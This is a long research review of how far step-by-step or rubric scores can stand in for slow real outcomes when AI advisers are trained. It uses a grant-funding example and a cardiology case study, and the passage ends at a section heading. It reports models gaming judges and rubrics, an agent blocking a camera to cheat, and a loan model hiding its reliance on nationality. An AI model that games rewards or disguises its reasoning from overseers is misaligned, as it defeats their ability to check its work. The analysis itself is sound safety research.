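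Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found a narrower use for step scores. A system that learns by comparing its attempts at a problem gets no guidance from final answers if every attempt fails, which happened to a small model on 46% of the problems in one standard set. They used step scores only on such problems, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for that model and 12% for a larger one. When a single total built from the step scores replaced the check on final answers, training raised the scores but not the share of right answers. The successful method still needs known answers to detect that every attempt has failed.

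### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

It may be possible to train a step checker without labelled steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model read a solution, write out its thoughts, label each step and then say whether the answer was right. The reward depended only on that final verdict. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a small model's score for finding the first wrong step from 60 to 85, higher than every other trained process reward model they tested. Training a similar model to solve problems did not improve its step checking, so the gain did not simply come from being better at mathematics.

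Fan and colleagues also derived a condition for this to work. It gives a minimum for how much the model's written thoughts must reveal about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before thinking − uncertainty left by the model's wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome once the correctness of every step is known

Suppose half the solutions are right, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If a model misjudges 10% of outcomes, we subtract 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the correctness of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to zero and the thoughts must contain about 0.53 bits about the steps. For the funding adviser, suppose half its recommendations are sound, and 70% of sound ones and 30% of unsound ones succeed. Knowing the quality of every step would still leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty about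 the outcome. Even if a model always predicted the outcome correctly, its thoughts would be guaranteed to contain only 0.12 bits about the steps.

The results on agent tasks fit this explanation. On these tasks, the training raised models' success rate at finding the first bad action by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and the best model still found it less than half the time. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if none of its recorded actions is clearly wrong.

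Training quickly improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts on outcomes, but its score for finding wrong steps peaked early and then fell. Anyone who saw only the outcome verdicts would have thought its checking was still improving. Fan and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut for recognising solutions that end in wrong answers without working out where they go wrong. A related model, which had earlier learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length, improved at both tasks. The researchers suggest stopping training once outcome accuracy levels off and the written reasoning gets shorter.

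### What a distant outcome reveals about an early step

Two theoretical results seem to conflict on whether outcomes alone are enough. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, in standard reinforcement learning settings, learning from outcomes requires at most polynomially more data than learning from steps. The extra data may grow with the square of the number of steps, for example, but not exponentially. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proved that the number of outcomes needed to tell whether an early step was good can grow exponentially with its distance from the end.

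Emadi compares two possibilities, that a given step was good or that it was bad. Let Δ² measure how different the situation right after the step would be in the two cases. Each later step blurs the difference, so that at most a fraction η survives. If h steps remain, the number of outcomes needed to tell the two cases apart is at least roughly:

n ≈ 1 / (η^h × Δ²)

With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, evaluating a step 10 places from the end requires about 29 outcomes. At 50 places it requires about 1,900, and at 100 places about 380,000. A foundation with 20 outcomes could evaluate steps only up to about seven places from the end, or about two if η were 0.7. Writing many continuations from the same step helps only a little, because their results are correlated.

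Jia and colleagues' result assumes bounded concentrability, meaning that the system being evaluated or trained must not reach any situation vastly more often than the system that produced the data. Long chains of reasoning can break this assumption. If a situation arises only after 20 particular choices, and a new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each one, it will reach that situation about a million times as often. Emadi places his own setting outside the result because concentrability there grows exponentially with the number of steps. He also assumes that every later step blurs the difference, so that η is below 1. If each different situation led to a different next one, the difference would not fade and his exponential limit would disappear.

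His limit matters less if only success counts, because a step has almost no effect on the chance of success when the outcome reveals almost nothing about it. In the example, whether a step 100 places from the end is good or bad changes that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The limit matters more when many small faults add up, or when people need the reasoning itself to be sound. Neither theorem helps a foundation that has no outcomes yet.

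### The level of evidence reached

There is good evidence that, in school and competition mathematics, attempts whose steps are rated higher are more likely to reach the correct answer. This depends on the checker, though, since none of the three that Zhang and colleagues compared beat a majority vote.

There is much less evidence at the training level. Uesato and colleagues measured wrong answers and wrong steps for ten versions of their system, and the two error rates had a correlation of about 0.91, above the 0.85 that Germany's health assessment institute treats as high. But all ten versions share one base model and one set of problems, and some differ only in how the researchers chose among solutions. Among the six versions with the fewest wrong steps, the correlation is only about 0.3, although differences that small could easily be noise. Annotators with reference solutions identified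 the wrong steps, so the step error rates are also a better measure of reasoning than any S the foundation could obtain. Agrawal and colleagues report a clear case in which training raised step scores without raising success.

Fan and colleagues tested whether models could find the first bad action in agent tasks, but did not establish whether agents with higher step scores succeed more often. No study here covers a task whose outcome takes years to arrive. Unless results from mathematics carry over, the funding adviser therefore has only the weakest level of evidence, that good steps plausibly lead to success.

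## Does a step score stay accurate once a model is trained on it?

Before training its adviser, the foundation can check the panel's marks only on recommendations the untrained adviser wrote. Once it starts selecting or rewarding high marks, it will see more of whatever earns them, including rare mistakes. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 contains a flaw that the panel always misses and that earns a higher mark than any sound argument. A validation sample of 200 recommendations has an 82% chance of containing no such flaw. If the foundation keeps the recommendation with the highest mark for each decision, it will keep a flawed one less than 1% of the time when the adviser writes eight, but 63% of the time when it writes 1,000. Rewarding high marks can do more damage than selecting for them, because training makes the flaw more common.

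### How true quality rises and then falls

Researchers call this problem overoptimisation: improving a proxy past the point where the true outcome improves with it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for reward models that rate a whole response. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell.

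They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log [P_new(response) / P_old(response)], taken over the new model's responses

At a KL of 2, a typical response is about seven times as likely to come from the new model as from the old one. For choosing the best of N responses, KL is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for the best of eight and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of KL and fitted two curves for the gain in true quality, R:

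Best of N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N gain peaks at d = 2, or about the best of 150. By the best of 22,000, it has fallen by a quarter from that peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger imitations had a smaller β and so declined less. The curves do not give a safe distance that applies everywhere, because reinforcement learning covers far more distance than best-of-N for a similar improvement.

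Random error in the score explains part of the shortfall. If true quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a response that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. This kind of error makes progress slower than the score suggests, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any that the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep scoring them higher at lengths where this is no longer true. They also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

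Later work supports the general shape of the reinforcement learning curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the amount of preference data also limits the achievable gain. If a reward model learned from M comparisons between responses, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, KL). Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 would therefore raise the limit set by the data by only about 20%. Moving the system further than the data supports brings no additional gain and risks overoptimisation.

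All three studies used a model to supply the "true" quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any gap between the ratings and what people want.

### Training on rubrics

A rubric, which lists criteria for a good answer to a particular question, resembles the panel's step score more closely than a single overall rating does. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

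*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative rubric experiment, because the experiment separates a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using rewards from either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training updates, three stronger models graded the answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated the share of criteria credited by the training judge since the previous check that all three stronger models rejected.

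| Questions and training judge | Agreement with the stronger models before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria. Among the judge's new credits, the share that stronger models considered wrong rose from 39% to 65% by the end of training. The 10% isn't directly comparable with these figures because it is a share of all criteria, not of new credits. Models up to four times larger showed a similar rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step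 450.

The strong judge mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the trained model's answers did not get better overall. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and overall quality by 1.02. This looks like the surrogate paradox, because the rubric score rose while the quality of the answers fell.

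The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they trained each version only once. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) also found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some aspects of quality decline as the total rubric score rises. The foundation's panel could create the same incentive if it gives marks for each risk a recommendation discusses but rarely checks whether the discussion is right.

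In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two judges to score a medical model during training. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the judges, but not why one score fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes, so they also examined the answers and found increasingly formulaic writing. Randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline but did not stop it.

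### Training on step scores and milestones

Checking final answers in mathematics measures the truth better than a stronger judge does. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced that check with the product of the step scores in training, their smaller model solved 14.2% of problems on one standard test, compared with 39.8% when it trained on final answers. A larger model from the same family lost far less, solving 61.0% when trained on step scores and 61.7% when trained on final answers.

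They also scored attempts with a second process reward model that was not used in training. Attempts from the system trained on step scores averaged 0.51 on the training scorer and 0.03 on the independent one. Their own method, which used step scores only when every attempt at a problem had failed, averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The two scorers ranked the systems in opposite orders, so the independent scorer was not just harsher overall. The system trained on step scores had learned to produce steps that the training scorer rated highly and the independent one did not.

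Training on step scores can still improve a model. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate phone apps. On their main test, training on step scores raised the larger model's success rate from 32.8% to 36.2%, while training on outcomes raised it to 39.7%. Rewarding both outcomes and milestones, such as reaching the search page, raised it to 44.0%. For a smaller model, step scores did slightly better than outcomes, at 27.5% against 26.7%, and the combination again did best. But Zheng and colleagues took the milestones from successful runs, so the foundation would have to wait for its outcomes before using this method.

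### Approving each action in advance

A model can also game step scores over several steps. Suppose the adviser first recommends a pilot study and later recommends a full grant, citing the pilot's results. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the first recommendation with the reward for the second. The adviser could then learn to choose easy pilots because they make the later case look strong. Scoring each step does not remove this incentive if training still adds up the scores across steps.

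Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to remove it. For each action:

1. The system proposes the action.
2. The overseer estimates how much the action would help with the rest of the task, without seeing what follows.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely, using only this approval and any immediate reward.
4. The system continues to the next action, and training never passes later rewards back.

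If r is the immediate reward and A the overseer's approval, the two methods maximise different quantities at step i:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

The adviser can still make long-range plans, but only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tried two other tasks besides the coding task in which a model wrote its own tests. In one, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA produced summaries that passed the monitor. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, however, changing only the nationality sharply reduced the model's accuracy, so its decisions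 still depended on nationality. Training on written reasoning can therefore improve how the reasoning looks without improving how the system behaves. Under MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

In the other task, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the published data and a small experiment in which a trained model replaced the ideal overseer.

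| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, approval from a trained model | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and it usually failed at everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat.

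MONA's performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible plan if the overseer has perfect foresight, and does at least as well as an expert if approval is based on that expert's expected results. When they added noise to the approval in the camera task, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but it cheated again when it planned too far ahead. Basing approval on actual results doesn't solve this problem. When they scored each loan summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the dependence on nationality returned.

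The foundation's panel would therefore need to predict which actions lead to useful research in ten years, and nobody has shown that it can do this. MONA also leaves the adviser with an incentive to make a single recommendation look better than it is. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes expects explanations written for auditors to gradually turn into subtle manipulation, and into disinformation where the auditors can't check them.

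### Checking the score again during training

The score used in training gives no warning when it stops being accurate. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, even when the stronger judges' scores had peaked much earlier. The foundation needs some real outcomes to compare with the panel's marks. It could get them from questions that resolve within weeks or months, such as whether a laboratory will reproduce a published result or whether a team will recruit its first hundred patients on time. The check would work like this:

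1. Before training, set aside a large pool of these questions. Have the untrained adviser answer a sample, and have the panel score its reasoning before the results arrive. Record the success rate at each score level and overall.
2. Decide when to repeat the check and how large a decline will stop training.
3. At each of these points, pause training and have the current adviser answer new questions from the pool. The panel scores the answers without knowing which version of the adviser wrote them.
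4. When the results arrive, compare the success rates with the original ones.
5. Stop if success at a given score has fallen by more than the agreed amount, or if overall success has fallen. Return to the last version that passed.

The gap in success between high-scored and low-scored attempts can stay the same while success falls at every score, so checking that high-scored attempts still do better isn't enough. If the success rate among high-scored attempts falls, the old relation between S and Y no longer holds, and the foundation has lost its evidence for continuing to reward S. The adviser hasn't necessarily become worse, since better presentation may have moved weaker attempts into the high-scored group.

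The checks require many questions. The foundation needs about 350 high-scored attempts from before training and 350 from the checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their success rate from 70% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the checks also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one.

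After stopping, the foundation could revise the score using the adviser's latest attempts. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model in each, would add βd log k to the final gain. They assumed α and β stay the same in every round, and did not test the prediction. New labels would not remove the shortfall from random error.

A failed check is a good reason to stop, but a passed check provides much less evidence about slow outcomes. Suppose the adviser learns to exaggerate how widely other researchers will use a result. The panel gives its grant recommendations higher marks, while its answers about replication and recruitment remain as reliable as before, so it passes every check. The foundation could ask a stronger judge to review the recommendations, but that judge may make the same mistake as the panel. The ten-year results would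 reveal the exaggeration long after the foundation had spent the money.

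## Do results from checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

Suppose the foundation's panel does well on questions that resolve within months, and answers with high step scores turn out right far more often than answers with low ones. The foundation can rely on this for ten-year grants only if a given score goes with the same chance of success in both cases:

P(Y | S, quick questions) = P(Y | S, ten-year grants)

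This is the comparability assumption again, and for an AI adviser it could fail for several reasons.

Checkable and uncheckable tasks may differ in subject matter. Grant officers who can spot a weak statistical argument may miss a weak chemical one. Good reasoning may also be a weaker sign of success than it is in mathematics, because a well-argued research project can still fail if its predictions about nature turn out to be wrong.

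The outcome may take longer to arrive, which changes which steps matter. Staff and clinics mostly determine whether a team recruits its first hundred patients on time. But whether other researchers rely on the team's finding ten years later also depends on what competing groups discover, and the panel may be much worse at judging what they will discover.

The adviser may also become more capable than the panel. Suppose an early adviser writes ten flawed steps in every 100, and the panel catches eight of them. A later adviser writes only three, but they are subtler, and the panel catches one. The adviser has improved, but the panel now misses two-thirds of the flawed steps instead of one-fifth. Tests on the early adviser would not have revealed that the panel would miss a larger share later.

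### Hindsight tests

The foundation can study ten-year outcomes without waiting ten years if it tests the panel on old decisions:

1. Take proposals that the foundation received in 2015.
2. Have the adviser write a recommendation for each, using only information from that time.
3. Have the panel score the reasoning without knowing what happened to the project.
4. Compare the scores with the results ten years later.

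The test is fair only if neither the adviser nor the panel knows the results. Suppose half of all recommendations score high and half of all projects succeed, with no connection between the two. If the panel remembers what happened to one project in five and scores those by their outcomes, 60% of high-scored projects will succeed, compared with 40% of low-scored ones, a 20-point gap that would make a worthless score look useful.

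AI systems are especially likely to know the results, because their training data include much of what people have written since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that ask language models to predict events that have already happened. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but it is only approximate. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, said it had no record of a meeting that year between the American and Chinese presidents. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

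Restricting the model to old documents is also difficult. Some web pages carry the wrong date, and search engines rank old pages using newer information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A model's release date is the only strict limit on what information it can contain. If the foundation's adviser model was released last year, a test without leakage can cover only the past year's outcomes. The foundation could run a fair ten-year test on a model trained entirely on text from before 2015, but the result might not apply to the much more capable adviser it uses now.

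The choice of past cases can also bias the test. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If that question appears in a test compiled in 2025, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way. The foundation would make the same mistake if it included a grant from 2022 because the project had already succeeded, so it should include only grants whose ten years are up.

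Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. A foundation that chose past projects from memory would similarly choose too many famous successes, so it should draw the projects at random from its archive.

Many outcomes also depend on the same few events. With one lucky guess about the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, a forecaster could do well on dozens of questions about 2025. The outcomes of biomedical grants from 2015 might likewise all depend on whether a particular laboratory technique worked. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates. They show that these flaws could have inflated published results, but not that any of them did.

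### Can AI systems judge research?

Experiments on AI often produce results within days or weeks, so predicting those results is a version of the funding adviser's task that can be checked sooner. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could tell which of two research ideas would work better. A conference paper had compared each pair of ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that won on more of them counted as the better one, so the model was scored against actual outcomes. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's cutoff date. It chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before the training.

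Human experts did badly on 45 pairs about language processing. The majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the model. Each researcher voted with the majority of their own group about 75% of the time, only a little more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins.

Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have read about. The model got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

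Their most relevant result for process-based oversight is that the model was less accurate when they trained it to write out its reasoning before naming the winner. It reached 77% when trained only to name the winner, and 48% when trained on examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right answer. They suspect that much of this reasoning was unsound. The more accurate version gives a verdict without an explanation, so its accuracy is no evidence that an overseer can recognise good steps.

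*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests transfer more directly, again using experimental results as the standard. The researchers collected over 2,600 experimental records from nine research environments and used language models to predict which experiments were worth running. Knowledge from the same environment increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, compared with 11.6% for knowledge from other environments. Most of the benefit therefore carried over, although all nine environments involved training or running AI models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports success at predicting measured results, but only in language processing.

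*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) judged language models by how often they preferred the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. For judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%, so the rise was not just due to partners persuading each other.

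For the final test, they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, and they estimated that researchers agreed on these 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs at maximum reasoning effort, but only 48% at low effort. No other model clearly beat chance.

Even a model that matched the researchers perfectly might not choose the proposals that work. If two researchers each have a chance p of being right and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 53% of the time, each is right about 62% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, as people with similar training probably do, each is right less often. Baig and colleagues' filters also removed many of the close calls, where a funding panel would most need help.

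Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found much better research judgement when it was measured by outcomes. On eight AI research problems, a model designed a series of experiments and a separate AI agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. But Claude saw the results of each experiment before designing the next, whereas the models in *TASTE*, like the foundation's panel, had to judge proposals before there were any results.

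Quick feedback also helped the AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which worked on ten faults in small language models, such as deception. The agents trained a model for about 30 minutes, saw its benchmark scores, some of which came from language models, and tried again. For every fault, their top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues caution that success on these measurable faults may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

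### When the overseer is weaker than the system

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers. She called it sandwiching, because the AI system is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts supervise the system with help from AI, and the experts then check how well they did. Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple version in 2022 with multiple-choice questions. People answered more accurately when they could chat with an unreliable AI assistant than when they worked without it, and they also did better than the assistant alone.

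Sandwiching requires experts who know the right answers, and there may be none for ten-year research grants. It also requires experts who are more capable than the system, and Sherburn's result shows that they are becoming harder to find in some fields.

Weak-to-strong tests, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023, replace the human overseer with a weaker AI model. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers then measure how much of the stronger model's ability this brings out:

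performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, training on the weak labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

In 2026 Anthropic researchers gave AI agents the job of improving this kind of training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic reported that the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap after a total of 800 hours of work, but calculating that figure required correct labels.

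Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to practice, in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data to correct the ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on the data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit scores guided the search, but the foundation has no such measure for a ten-year grant.

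Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether an AI overseer stays accurate as the systems it judges improve. They trained language models to judge which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, using solutions from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on solutions from newer models, which solved 42–50%. Retraining on the newer models' solutions raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points, but the researchers needed the correct answers to label those solutions.

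Judges lost somewhat more accuracy on new questions. Singh and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on new solutions to questions from its training with its accuracy on questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by about five points on average and by 10.2 at most. These losses are modest, but the foundation's overseer would have to handle much larger differences than the study tested, since all the questions came from one collection of olympiad-style mathematics and the older and newer models came out within a year of each other.

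### Why variety matters more than quantity

The foundation can at least measure how much the panel's reliability varies among tasks with known outcomes. Suppose it tries k kinds of question, such as whether results will replicate, whether trials will recruit on time and whether engineers will meet a deadline. For each kind, it measures how much more often high-scored answers succeed than low-scored ones. Let τ be the typical variation in this advantage from one kind to another, and s the sampling error within each kind. The typical error in predicting the advantage for a new kind of question is then:

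√(τ² + τ²/k + s²/k)

Suppose τ is 10 percentage points. If half the answers score high and about half succeed, s is about 10 points with 100 questions and 1 point with 10,000.

| Questions tested | Typical error for a new kind |
|---|---|
| One kind, 100 questions | 17 points |
| One kind, 10,000 questions | 14 points |
| Ten kinds, 100 questions each | 11 points |

More questions of the same kind reduce only s, so 1,000 varied questions are more useful here than 10,000 similar ones. With only one kind of question, the foundation could not estimate τ.

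Chen and colleagues found that when their agents worked to improve only one benchmark, the methods did not generalise. In the main experiments, they used three to five benchmarks for each fault and scored each method by the geometric mean of its gains. A method therefore scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. The foundation could similarly require that a change in training improve success on every kind of question it can check.

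But the formula assumes that the new kind of question differs from the tested kinds no more than those differ from one another. Ten-year grants may well differ more. If every test question resolves within a year, covering more subjects won't show how the panel's reliability changes over a decade. Models that do well across many benchmarks can also fall short at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index.

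The foundation should therefore vary the wait and the adviser's ability as well as the subject. If the advantage of high-scored answers fell from 30 points on one-month questions to 15 on three-year questions, the foundation would have reason to expect little from the panel's scores at ten years. A steady advantage would justify using the panel on new subjects with similar waits and advisers. Relying on the panel for ten-year grants would still mean assuming that the advantage stays steady for another seven years.

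## What has medicine learned about judging treatment before the outcome is known?

Doctors often rely on a proxy for years before anyone finds out whether it predicts what happens to patients. Unlike the foundation, they have been able to check many of their proxies afterwards, because large randomised trials measured both the proxy and the outcome. Some proxies predicted outcomes very well, but at least one led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed patients.

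### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors had good reasons to think they could save heart attack survivors by suppressing premature heartbeats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that increases in these beats were associated with a death rate four times as high. The mechanism was also convincing, since premature beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that stops the heart from pumping and soon kills. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats very effectively.

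Doctors had two of the three levels of evidence: a plausible mechanism and an association among patients. No trial had shown that drugs which reduced the beats also reduced deaths. Regulators still approved encainide and flecainide for serious arrhythmias, and doctors prescribed them more and more.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) relays an account by the philosopher Bennett Holman. In Holman's account, the cardiologist Bernard Lown, who promoted the theory that premature heartbeats trigger sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. Drug companies and the FDA, the American drug regulator, then held a conference on what evidence the drugs would need. The cardiologist leading its expert panel had company support, and he steered the panel towards accepting suppression of the beats, rather than survival, as evidence.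 If Holman is right, the people who stood to gain from an easy proxy helped choose it. A company selling AI advisers would have a similar interest in how overseers judge the advisers' reasoning.

The trial began in 1987. Its researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour, few or no symptoms, and a weakened heart. Each patient first took one or more of the drugs without blinding. Only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80% entered the main comparison, and the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, adds that runs of rapid beats had to fall by 90%. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown a large improvement in the proxy. The researchers then randomly gave each of these patients either the drug that had reduced their premature beats or a matching placebo. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits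 had entered the comparison, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989).

The researchers had planned to test statistically only for benefit. The board monitoring the trial asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm, though it did not expect to need one. In September 1988 the board reviewed results in which the two groups were identified only by code. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board decided that 22 deaths were too few to act on and did not ask which group was which. By April 1989 there had been 33 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia among patients taking encainide or flecainide and 9 among those on placebo, and the board stopped the part of the trial testing those two drugs.

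The 1989 report listed 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. After late reports came in, the final figures were 63 of 755 (8.3%) and 26 of 743 (3.5%). Summaries such as NEJM Clinician's describe all 89 events as deaths, but the table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce shows that eight were resuscitated cardiac arrests, seven on the drugs and one on placebo. That leaves 56 deaths against 25, so the drugs still more than doubled the death rate.

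Moricizine had been doing slightly better than placebo when the board stopped the other two drugs, and the researchers continued testing it alone. This time they also compared it with placebo during the first two weeks of treatment. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo died suddenly, and the board stopped that trial too.

Drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients that showed no sign of this danger, according to Pratt and Moye (1990) in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*. This was probably because some heart attack survivors die suddenly whatever they take, so the extra deaths show up only in comparison with a similar group not taking the drug. Pratt and Moye also found that patients on placebo died of arrhythmia unusually rarely, about as rarely as patients in earlier trials who had no arrhythmia. Choosing patients whose irregular heartbeats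 a drug could suppress may have meant choosing healthier patients. A doctor who compared them with patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs failed to suppress could then have seen better survival and credited the drugs. The foundation could make the same mistake by comparing decisions where training raised the adviser's score with decisions where it did not, because the scores may have risen mainly on the easy decisions.

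In 1988 the board saw counts of 3 against 19, which would have crossed its boundary for harm. When staff later gathered the missing reports for that date, the counts became 10 against 22, which would not have crossed it. The board was right to be wary of a small early count, even though the drugs were causing harm. It stopped the trial after about 15% of the expected events. More patients would have died if it had waited for half of them, and it could stop early only because it had a boundary and a supply of outcome data from the start.

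### A proxy that passed

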